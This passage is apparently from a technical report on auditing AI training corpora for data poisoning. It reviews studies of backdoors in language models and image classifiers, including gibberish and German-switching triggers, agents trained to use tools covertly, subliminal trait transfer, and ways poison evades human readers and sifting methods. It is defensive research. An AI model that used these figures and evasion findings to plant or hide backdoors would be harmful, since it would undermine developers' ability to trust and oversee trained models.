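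Other parts of the collections are among the best candidates for high purity. Common Pile contains American books from before 1929, court decisions, and records of British parliamentary debates going back to 1918. Nobody could have written the older texts to influence a language model. Poison could still enter when someone scans, corrects or stores them, but those steps are easier to control than the open web.

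Langlais and colleagues corrected scanning errors with a model based on Llama 3 8B. They report that the model is generally faithful to the original but can rewrite badly damaged passages instead of just correcting them. A nineteenth-century page may therefore contain sentences written by a model trained in the 2020s. An auditor who relies on the text's age should use the uncorrected scan, or at least compare the two versions.

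The main weakness of these collections is coverage. Common Pile has little from personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies or sports. Much of Common Corpus is historical or administrative, and it shares less than 2% of its pages with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb. Langlais and colleagues present this as an advantage, because their collection adds text that other training datasets lack. For an auditor, it means the cleanest parts of the collection look least like the corpus being audited.

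### Text from paid writers or language models

An auditor can also pay people to write a slice. Each document then has a known author and date, and the auditor can store it securely from the start. If each document took an hour, 10,000 of them would take about five years of full-time work, which a large developer could afford. A writer or supplier could still insert poison or have a language model do the writing. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for outside data and say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove its integrity. Commissioned text is also likely to represent the web poorly, because the writers would have to imitate its abandoned pages, half-finished arguments and badly translated product descriptions.

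A language model can produce such imitations cheaply and in any quantity. But its output is only as trustworthy as the model, and most capable models were trained on the same kind of web data that the auditor wants to check. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass hidden behaviour on to later models through the text it generates. That text need not look suspicious, because in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This happens only when both models come from the same base model, so an auditor should at least record which model generated each document and avoid text from models closely related to the one under development.

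Having a model rewrite existing web pages doesn't reliably clean them either. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the more unnatural kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two thirds of the false or slanted claims, presumably because a faithful rewrite preserves what the original says.

An auditor could depend less on web data by generating the slice with a model trained on better-documented text. Kandpal and colleagues trained two such models, each with seven billion parameters, entirely on text from Common Pile. The auditor would know much more about the training data of either model than about that of most models, but the data would still include forum posts and public code that strangers contributed.

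## Checking a slice by sampling and human inspection

An auditor who doesn't fully trust any of these sources can randomly sample documents from the corpus and have people read them. Such a slice may well be clean if poison is rare, but to rely on it, the auditor needs to know how rare the poison is and how well people recognise it.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

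Researchers have usually described a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it needs. If the share matters, an attacker needs more documents as the corpus grows, and a random sample of moderate size will usually include some of them. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share matters by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose by more than 50.

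The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest. For the German-switching backdoor, the team continued training a half-trained model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a backdoor worked.

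These backdoors were simple, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the German one. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

The number needed also varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs with a backdoor that makes an AI agent use its tools covertly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, but such backdoors were common from about 1,000. Success did not vary steadily with the poisoned share of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 documents had only a weak effect for a more complex behaviour learned in pretraining. The effect appeared on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 therefore applies to particular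 backdoors, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a constant.

Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares of tokens, but their results before instruction tuning fit the number of poisoned tokens better. They trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share, the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. That could explain why the smallest dose had more effect on larger models. Models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens moved by similar amounts. The 65-million-parameter model received about 260,000 at the 0.01% dose and moved 9.5 points, while the 709-million-parameter model received about 280,000 at the 0.001% dose and moved 11.1. This comparison is rough because Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to separate count from share.

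*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a single artificial neuron that is simple enough to solve exactly. Let *π* be the poisoned share and *α* the strength of the trigger, or how far it shifts an input. If the model can only weigh fixed features, a successful attack needs *α* to grow in proportion to *π*<sup>−1/2</sup>. If the model learns its own features, it can learn to detect the trigger directly, and *α* need only grow in proportion to *π*<sup>−1/4</sup>. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger 10 times stronger, compared with 100 times stronger when the features are fixed.

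The theory doesn't quite predict a constant count, since the trigger must still get somewhat stronger as the poisoned share falls. If the theory holds more widely, rare poison should be a little easier to see. But the supporting experiments used synthetic data and small images, and it isn't obvious what trigger strength would mean in text.

Other kinds of harm do depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a language model becomes at predicting ordinary clean text. They compared poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way, and found that the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share *ε*:

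Δ ≈ *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>

*C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* is 1, halving the poisoned share halves the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* would generally be 2 in a sufficiently smooth problem. They measured fractional values instead, which they attribute to data in which rare examples carry much of the information. Their exact results are for a simplified model. They used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies and warn that the law may not extend to very small rates.

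An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general needs more poisoned data as the corpus grows, and a modest random sample is likely to contain some of it.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in fine-tuning experiments that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They told one model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the second model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was zero when all or none of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

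Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists, which don't mention Michael, help the model learn that German goes with Michael rather than with the number task. When every example includes both, the model can't tell which one goes with German. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so both their number and their share of the data mattered. An auditor who trains a test model on only a suspicious batch could see nothing wrong with it.

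### How likely a random slice is to be clean

The hardest case for sampling is a small, fixed number of poisoned documents in a very large corpus. The example that follows is arithmetic on assumed figures, not a measurement. Suppose a corpus contains 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, which matches the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used. Suppose also that 250 of the documents are poisoned. The contamination rate is

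*ε* = 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.00000096

By the formulas given earlier, a random slice of 10,000 documents then contains 0.0096 poisoned documents on average and has about a 99% chance of containing none. The slice has to be drawn at random from the whole corpus, because 10,000 consecutive documents from one crawl file might all come from a few sites, and poison may be concentrated there.

The 99% depends on the assumption that only 250 documents are poisoned. The auditor can test that assumption by reading a larger random sample. If the true rate is *ε* or higher, the chance of finding no poison in *n* documents is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, this chance must be no more than 5%:

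(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *ε*) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *ε*, ln(1 − *ε*) is very close to −*ε*, so

*n* ≥ 3 / *ε*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it requires inspecting about 3.1 million documents and finding none poisoned, assuming the inspector recognises every poisoned document. An inspector who recognises only a fraction *d* of them finds them at the rate *dε*, so the requirement becomes 3 / (*dε*) documents. An inspector who misses 86%, roughly the share people missed in one class of poisoned images described below, would have to read about 22 million.

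The table repeats the calculation for higher rates. The last row uses 0.13%, the upper limit derived from the work of Graf and colleagues for poisoning through comment sections.

| Contamination rate | Poisoned documents expected in a slice of 10,000 | Chance that the slice is clean | Sample needed, perfect inspector | Sample needed, inspector who misses 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000096% (250 documents) | 0.0096 | 99% | 3.1 million | 22 million |
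| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | 300,000 | 2.1 million |
| 0.01% | 1 | 37% | 30,000 | 214,000 |
| 0.13% | 13 | about 0.0002% | 2,300 | 16,500 |

Sampling is practical for ruling out heavy contamination. Inspecting a few thousand documents could show that the rate is below 0.13%, if the inspector can see the poison. Showing that it is below one in a million is much harder. A thousand-token document is about 750 words and takes roughly three minutes to read. At 1,800 working hours a year, one person would need almost 90 years to read 3.1 million documents and more than 600 to read 22 million. A large developer could hire enough people for the smaller task, but the expense would be hard to justify when the result is only an upper limit on the rate.

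A perfect inspector could establish whether the slice is clean by reading its 10,000 documents, which would take about 500 hours, and wouldn't need the larger sample. But real inspectors miss some poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.13%, an inspector who misses 86% of them would leave about 11 of the expected 13 in the slice. At the lowest rate in the table, the slice would probably be clean without any inspection. With an inspector this weak, trust in the slice depends almost entirely on the poison being rare, which the auditor can't easily confirm.

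The figure of 22 million assumes that an inspector has a 14% chance of noticing each poisoned document. If one kind of poison looks exactly like ordinary text, *d* is zero for that kind, and no sample is large enough to detect it.

An auditor can't learn what the poison looks like from a slice that happens to be clean, because the slice contains only ordinary text.

### How much poison people miss in images

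Zeng and colleagues measured how well people recognise poisoned images. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and poisoned 10% of the images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Three annotators inspected each dataset, and nobody saw more than one, so that experience with one attack couldn't affect the results for another. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

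Results depended on what the attack had changed. The last column below, calculated from the reported error rates, shows how much poison would remain if an auditor kept only the images that the annotators passed. It assumes the average false-alarm rate of 9.13% for every kind of attack.

| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed | Poisoned share of the images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
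| Label only | 1 | 8.33% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

People are good at spotting wrong labels, such as "truck" on a picture of a frog. They caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only the label, and almost as many when it had changed both the image and the label. When it had changed only the image and the label was still correct, they did little better than chance; flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned ones.

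Even the better inspection results may not be good enough. A poisoning rate of 1% ruined the frequency-based detector described earlier, and 0.8% ruined the repair method I-BAU. In the two easier cases, inspection reduced contamination from 10% to between 1.0% and 1.3%, which is still at or above both levels. Inspection would leave much less poison in a dataset that started with much less, but Zeng and colleagues also cite attacks that people usually miss and that work when only 0.05% of the training images are poisoned.

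The false alarms matter less, because an auditor building a slice can discard 9% of the clean images and draw replacements. The same error rate would be a serious problem across a whole corpus. The slice loses some coverage if people tend to reject clean images that are blurred or unusual.

The study used one dataset of very small images, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effects of resolution and subject matter to later work. Larger images might make some changes easier to see. But one image in ten was poisoned, and people looking for something that appears once in a million items may well pay less attention. The study also did not cover text, where readers usually have no label to compare with the content.

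### How well people and language models inspect text

There is less evidence about text. The closest to a human study is by Zhang and colleagues, who studied the tool that serves crawlers code with deliberate errors and also produces faulty text. Three team members checked 322 of its documents against a short list of errors and found at least one error in 219 (68%). Their agreement on which documents were faulty had a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

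So careful readers with a clear checklist can agree about errors. But these readers knew that every document came from a poisoning service. An inspector reading a random slice would have to pick out the same documents from ordinary web pages, which contain plenty of honest mistakes. One of the service's documents was a fluent baseball report that named a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros. A baseball fan would notice the error at once, but other readers would have to look the team up. The original readers found no errors in 103 of the documents. Some of these may be harmless, but an inspector looking for errors would pass them all.

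Language models could read far more text than people can. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same checklist, and the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The study treated the human majority as correct, so some of the disagreement could come from errors that the people missed. Still, the scores were low enough that the team used only the human labels.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a more direct test on poisoned fine-tuning examples. It tested three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. The best result came from one of the programs when it examined only the responses, and it still missed most of the poisoned examples. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that are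 poisoned, was 0.378 out of 1. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary, relevant questions and answers, so judging their quality was unlikely to expose them.

The number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues are an extreme case, because a reader could check every one without finding anything wrong. The team kept only responses that were lists of whole numbers in the requested format, so no poisoned example contained a word of German. In another of their experiments, the poisoned examples gave American bird names that are no longer in use, and the clean ones gave names from the same book that are still in use. Training on the mixture led a model to answer general questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, but only when the prompt mentioned Michael. After seeing many examples side by side, a reader might notice that the old names always appeared with Michael, but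 any single example would look like a harmless answer about birds.

An auditor can estimate what fraction of poisoned documents an inspector catches by hiding known examples among the documents to be read, much as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for testing filters. If the inspector finds 70 out of 100, the auditor can use 0.7 for *d* in the sampling formula. As with filters, the estimate applies only to poison like the planted documents, so an inspector who reliably finds false facts may still miss number lists entirely.

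## Selecting a clean slice automatically

If people can't reliably tell which examples are clean, a program might do better. Zeng and colleagues define the data sifting problem as selecting a clean subset without outside help. The subset can be small, but nearly every item in it must be clean, and the method has to work without information about the kind of poison present.

Outlier removal tries to find as many bad items as possible and keeps the rest, so a good method misses few bad items and discards few good ones, whereas a sifter can reject 95% of the clean data and still succeed. Han and colleagues criticise cleaning methods that start without verified examples for tending to discard a lot of clean data along with the poison. In sifting, the main drawback of discarding clean data is reduced coverage, since the rejected items may include whole kinds of data.

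### Five simple selection rules

An outlier score can still serve as a sifting rule if the auditor keeps the items with the lowest scores. Zeng and colleagues tested five such rules on CIFAR-10:

- Distance to the class mean keeps the images whose pixels are closest to the average image of their class.
- The model-inversion variant trains a model on the whole dataset, uses it to reconstruct a typical image of each class, and measures distance to that image instead.
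- Spectral filtering takes a trained model's internal features, finds the direction in which they vary most, and keeps the images that lie least far along it.
- Early loss uses the model's error on each image during the first five passes through the data. Models usually learn backdoored images quickly, so this rule keeps the images with the highest early error.
- Self-influence estimates how strongly each training image affects the model's error on that same image.

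Each rule selected 100 images per class. The table shows the percentage of clean images among the 100 from the attacked class. The first attack labels some images of cats "dog". Narcissus adds a faint trigger to correctly labelled images, and Poison Frogs alters correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. BadNets adds a patch to images and changes their labels.

| Selection rule | Cats labelled as dogs | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
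|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance to class mean | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Model-inversion variant | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Spectral filtering | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Early loss | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Self-influence | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

Ten of the 20 results are worse than random choice, and even in the best one, 6% of the selected images are poisoned. The model-inversion variant selected only poisoned images under the Narcissus attack, probably because the model had learned the trigger as a typical feature of the class, so the reconstructed image resembled the poisoned images.

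The early-loss rule was designed for one attack and can fail on another. It selects images with high early loss, which mislabelled images tend to have because wrong labels are hard to predict. In a further test, where 20% of all the images had random wrong labels, about 90% of the images the rule selected were mislabelled.

Some of the rules did very well in particular cases. For example, self-influence selected a perfectly clean set under one clean-label attack (an attack that leaves the labels correct). But an auditor who doesn't know which attack is present can't know which rule to choose.

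### How Meta-Sift works

Zeng and colleagues then proposed their own method, Meta-Sift, which relies on the idea that a model trained only on the clean part of a dataset will predict the poisoned part badly. For example, a model that has seen only correctly labelled frogs will make a large error on a frog with a patch in the corner and the label "truck". So Meta-Sift looks for the split of the data in which a model trained on one part does worst on the other.

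Let *D* be the whole dataset, *B* the part used for training, and *L*(*θ*, *z*) the loss, or size of the error, that a model with parameters *θ* makes on item *z*. The task is to choose *B* so as to maximise

Σ<sub>*z* in *D* but not in *B*</sub> *L*(*θ*(*B*), *z*)

where *θ*(*B*) are the parameters that minimise

Σ<sub>*z* in *B*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *z*)

This is a two-level optimisation because scoring each candidate for *B* requires training a model first. *B* must also contain equally many items from each class and at least half of the data. The size requirement is meant to make *B* the clean part, assuming most of the data is clean. Without it, the poisoned part could be the one used for training.

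Solving this exactly would mean training a model on every possible subset. Meta-Sift instead gives each item *i* a weight *v<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs in the training part. The training step minimises Σ *v<sub>i</sub>* *L*(*θ*, *z<sub>i</sub>*), and the outer step adjusts the weights to maximise Σ (1 − *v<sub>i</sub>*) *L*(*θ*, *z<sub>i</sub>*). The weights can change gradually, so ordinary training methods can search for a good solution.

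Adjusting a separate weight for every item would be slow for a large dataset, so a small network with 100 nodes assigns each weight using only the item's current loss. The classifier first trains on all the data for one pass with every weight set to 1. In a second pass, for each batch of data, the program makes a trial update to the classifier, uses the result to adjust the weighting network, and then makes the actual update with the new weights. Stopping after this second pass leaves most weights high, which roughly enforces the condition that *B* holds most of the data.

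The trained classifier and its weighting network together form a sifter. The results depend partly on the random order of the batches, so Meta-Sift trains several sifters, usually five. Each sifter scores its own copy of the dataset, with the images randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. A clean image should keep a high weight through these changes. Meta-Sift averages each image's weights across the sifters and takes the images with the highest average weights from each class.

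Averaging over several sifters greatly increases the number of clean images that can be selected. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack, one sifter could select 1,550 images before including a poisoned one, and five could select 5,170. Using ten raised this only to 5,330. Without the random alterations, the limit was 280.

### The reported results and their conditions

In every main test, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested it on twelve attack settings on CIFAR-10, eleven on traffic signs, nine on celebrity faces, and nine on each of three small parts of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it took about 500 seconds. Three of the simpler rules need a trained model, and training that model alone took 5,411 seconds. Defences worked about as well with the selected images as with images known to be clean. Neural Cleanse, for example, reduced one attack's success rate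 to 16.42% with the selected images and to 18.83% with randomly chosen clean images.

The method also worked at lower contamination, down to 1% of the attacked class, and at 40%. At 50% it failed, and between about 12% and 32% of the images it selected were poisoned, depending on the attack. The method needs a clean majority within each class, not just overall, so an attacker who concentrates on a small class can break that majority with few poisoned items.

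The selection also stays clean only if it is a small share of the data. On the traffic-sign dataset, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images, a tenth of the total, when the attack changed only labels. Under the Narcissus attack, its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. Zeng and colleagues estimate that selecting about 5% of a dataset is generally safe.

They also tested poison designed to evade the method. In one test, they altered the poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data could predict them easily. In another, they altered the images so that existing sifters gave them high weights. When they retrained the sifters on the altered dataset, all 1,000 selected images were still clean. This is good evidence that the method resists evasion by BadNets, which still worked about 90% of the time after the changes. The evidence is much weaker for Narcissus, because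 the changes cut its success rate from 100% to below 10%, leaving little of a working attack to detect.

No independent test of Meta-Sift seems to have been published, nor any attack that defeats it. Its perfect record therefore comes from its designers' experiments, which used at most 50,000 images at a time. The designers split ImageNet into ten-class parts of roughly 13,000 images each.

### What carries over to web text

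Meta-Sift uses class labels to define the model's loss, to select items evenly across classes, and to identify the groups in which most items must be clean. For web text, an auditor could use a language model's next-word prediction error as the loss and treat topics or types of site as classes. But 250 poisoned documents would be a majority in any group with fewer than 250 clean ones.

A harder problem is that clean text is so varied. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) developed an earlier version of the same idea in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, and their proofs make this problem easy to see. They call two sets of data incompatible if training on one doesn't improve performance on the other. They test how well a set fits together by training a model on a random part of it and measuring the error on the whole set. They prove that if a dataset consists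 of two fully incompatible groups, the smallest subset with the lowest such error comes entirely from one of them.

Their program approximates this by repeatedly training on a sample and keeping the items the model predicts best, until a small, consistent group remains. It sets that group aside and repeats the process on the rest. A model trained on each group then votes on the others, with larger groups getting more votes, and the program keeps the groups that win a majority. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, this brought attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. It met that threshold in 50 of 55 scenarios when 5% of the attacked class was poisoned, and in 36 of 55 when 20% was.

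The proof shows that the groups can be separated, but it doesn't identify the poisoned one. To identify it, Jin and colleagues assume that a model trained on any clean subset does better than chance on any other clean subset. This is reasonable for photographs of ten kinds of object but much less so for web text, where training on English recipes barely helps a model predict Finnish court records or Fortran code. A vote among such groups could reject the court records only because few other groups resemble them.

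Meta-Sift would have a similar problem. Its objective sums the loss over every item outside *B*. In a corpus with one poisoned document in a million, nearly all of that sum would come from unusual clean text, so the split with the highest loss might separate common text from rare text, regardless of where the poison was.

The weights would still favour predictable documents, which might exclude some poison. A page of gibberish would have a high loss and probably stay out of the slice. But fluent false claims about a popular product could be as easy to predict as honest ones, and so could the poisoned number lists in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues. The weighting network's only input is the loss, so it can't separate a poisoned document from a clean one with the same loss. The slice would also tend to consist of licence texts, template pages and other predictable writing, so its coverage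 would be very poor.

Most poisoned text also resembles a clean-label attack, because it has no label that could be wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes clean-label poison as lying on or near the normal data, where simple label checks and basic spectral filters miss it. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that some defences designed to work without clean data perform poorly against clean-label attacks.

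### Sifting captioned images

Captioned web images are closer to web text because they are numerous and have no class labels. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) sift them by how well each image matches its caption. They first train a CLIP model on the images and captions separately, so that similar images group together and so do similar captions. They then train the model to match images with captions, using a single pass at a very low learning rate. After that pass, a picture of a cat paired with a caption about a plane should still be a poor match.

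The program then fits two overlapping bell curves to the matching scores, one for well-matched pairs and one for the rest. It keeps the pairs whose probability of belonging to the well-matched group exceeds a threshold. The table shows how the threshold affects the size and purity of the selection when 0.05% of the pairs are poisoned.

| Threshold | Web images: kept | Web images: poisoned share | MSCOCO: kept | MSCOCO: poisoned share | Visual Genome: kept | Visual Genome: poisoned share |
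|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.0% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11.4% | 0.000375% | 10.3% | 0.0025% | 7.2% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 0.00313% | 42.3% | 0.0113% | 45.3% | 0.0075% |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.00625% | 62.7% | 0.0213% | 65.6% | 0.0188% |

As with Meta-Sift, the program could make a completely clean selection only by keeping a small part of the data, here at most 7.2%. The best threshold also varied between datasets. At 0.95, the program kept over 50,000 of the million web images but essentially nothing from Visual Genome.

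Yang and colleagues used the selection in a full training procedure and reported that it cut the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested the same procedure independently in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* and found that targeted poisoning still succeeded 100% of the time. In their tests with the same type of image model, the selection step had an AUC of 46% to 86%, where 50% is chance. It did no better than chance on a clean-label attack, as expected, because the captions in that attack match the images. The two teams used different training settings and contamination rates, which may explain part of the gap.

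### Detecting poison by its sparse neighbourhood

Huang and colleagues instead train a CLIP model on the untrusted data in the ordinary way and examine how it represents each image. Images with the same trigger end up in a tight cluster, far from everything else. A search for isolated points in the full dataset could miss such a cluster. Koh and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour defence that failed in this way.

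Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each image with a random batch of about 2,000 pairs. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, the batch will usually contain no other poisoned image, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch will be clean and far away.

One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares the space around an item with the space around its neighbours. Let *d<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) be the distance from item *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, with *k* normally set to 16. Then

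SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) × Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *d<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) / *d<sub>k</sub>*(*o*)

where *o* runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of *q*. A score near 1 means that *q* has about as much space around it as its neighbours have. A much higher score means that *q* is isolated. Another score, called DAO, also adjusts for the local shape of the data and gave similar results.

The main tests used 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 0.01% to 0.1% were poisoned. The table gives SLOF results for two types of image model. The false-alarm rates are measured at the point where SLOF detects 95% of the poisoned pairs.

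| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | False alarms, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B-16 | False alarms, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 99.86% | 0.25% | 96.42% | 22.91% |
| Blended picture | 99.88% | 0.03% | 88.43% | 62.72% |
| Several triggers and targets | 98.74% | 4.36% | 86.16% | 56.07% |
| Clean-label patch | 97.10% | 11.23% | 71.48% | 79.08% |
| One targeted image | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.72% |

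Detection was very good with ResNet-50 but much less reliable with ViT-B-16. Huang and colleagues suggest that a developer who plans to train a ViT-B-16 can still use a ResNet-50 to clean the data. With ResNet-50, the clean-label attack was again the hardest to detect, and the detection AUC for it fell to 89.73% on CC12M, a larger dataset. The early-loss rule also did badly here, with an AUC between 28% and 64% using ResNet-50.

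Removing the most isolated 10% of the data and retraining barely changed accuracy and reduced attack success to below 1% in most cases. Attack success remained at 9.6% for an image-filter trigger and 15% for the attack with several triggers and targets.

An auditor could also take a reference slice from the pairs that remain after filtering. Suppose roughly that 0.07% of the 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, as in the clean-label test, and the auditor accepts the 11.23% false-alarm rate to remove 95% of the poison. About 80 poisoned pairs would be left among two million. A random slice of 20,000 would contain 0.8 poisoned pairs on average, compared with 14 before filtering, and would be clean about 45% of the time.

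Training the CLIP model took about 100 processor-hours, and scoring the 2.3 million pairs then took 15 minutes on four A100 processors. The method assumes that poison is rare. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data with the patch trigger, a batch contained about 200 poisoned images, which became one another's neighbours, and SLOF's AUC fell to 63%. Raising *k* to 256 brought it back to 99.99%.

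They tested one form of deliberate evasion, in which the attacker controls the training and tries to make the poisoned images look less isolated. Detection improved slightly. This result gives little information about attackers who can only add data to a web corpus, because they would have to evade the test in some other way.

For text, an auditor could compute the same score from a language model's representations of documents. But 2,000 random documents from a web corpus would include few close neighbours for a page about an obscure hobby or in a small language, so many clean pages would look isolated. The method also works only if the poisoned items share a feature strong enough to separate them from ordinary data, as a visible patch does. A handful of fluent documents about a common subject might not share such a feature.

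Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, and inspected the highest-scoring images by hand. Some were placeholders with the message that the image was no longer available. Others were similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a "number icon". The dataset contained 798 of these cake pictures, about 0.03% of its images.

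The team suspected that models had learned these pictures as an accidental backdoor. Starting from one of the cake pictures, they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image with the cake caption. The resulting pattern worked on 92.38% of test images with their own model, and one found the same way worked on 98.92% with a public model trained on CC12M. Two searches for a caption about a great white shark produced patterns that worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. Those searches started from random noise instead of a picture, so the comparison is not quite even, but the difference is large.

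Nobody appears to have planted the cake pictures, so they count as clean in the sense used here. A random slice of 20,000 pairs from the dataset would contain about seven of them.

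## What must be assumed before clean data can be recognised

The cake pictures in Conceptual Captions worked as a trigger even though nobody seems to have planted them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this overlap between triggers and natural features is unavoidable, and that defenders cannot tell a planted trigger from a natural feature unless they know something about the structure of the data. Every method of finding clean data therefore depends on an assumption, whether or not its designers state it.

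### Planted triggers and natural ones

In one of two ImageNet examples, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats looked only somewhat realistic, but better editing could fix that. People also photograph cats in real hats, so a detector that sees only images and labels must either flag some genuine photographs or let the planted ones through.

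The other example uses unmodified training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

Such accidents are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong answer on 93.82% of test images. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the verdict on 90% of test reviews. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 in the same models. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition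 of the training data.

A working trigger is therefore not proof of poisoning. A developer who only wants a safe model may not care about the difference, since Tao and colleagues could remove both kinds of trigger by retraining, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%. But the difference matters to an auditor looking for clean data, because "clean" describes an item's history, and two identical items can have different histories.

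### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort the usual assumptions into four families and describe how each can fail.

Many defences assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in a model's internal representation. Spectral filtering depends on this assumption, as does Huang and colleagues' search for sparse neighbourhoods. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned examples whose representations are close to those of clean ones.

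Some defences assume that the trigger takes a particular form, such as a small change to the image. A hat can also be a trigger, and it changes the image a lot without looking suspicious.

The defence by Jin and colleagues assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a model's performance on clean ones. This assumption can fail when the poison is correctly labelled, because a model also learns something about cats from an altered picture of a cat that still has the label "cat".

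Other defences assume that the clean data has enough features shared by more examples than an attacker could plant to train a good model. A defender can then train models on separate parts of the data and guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change the result. But many useful features of real data appear in only a few examples, so the guarantee covers very few poisoned examples unless the defender accepts a much less accurate model.

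Meta-Sift assumes that most of each class is clean and that a model trained on the clean part will predict the poisoned part badly.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker would find harder to break without spoiling the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a red square. For a feature *φ*, let *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly *k* other examples with it are in the training set. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the label that the example has in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such example:

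*s<sub>φ</sub>*(*k*) = *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*k* + 1) − *g<sub>φ</sub>*(*k*)

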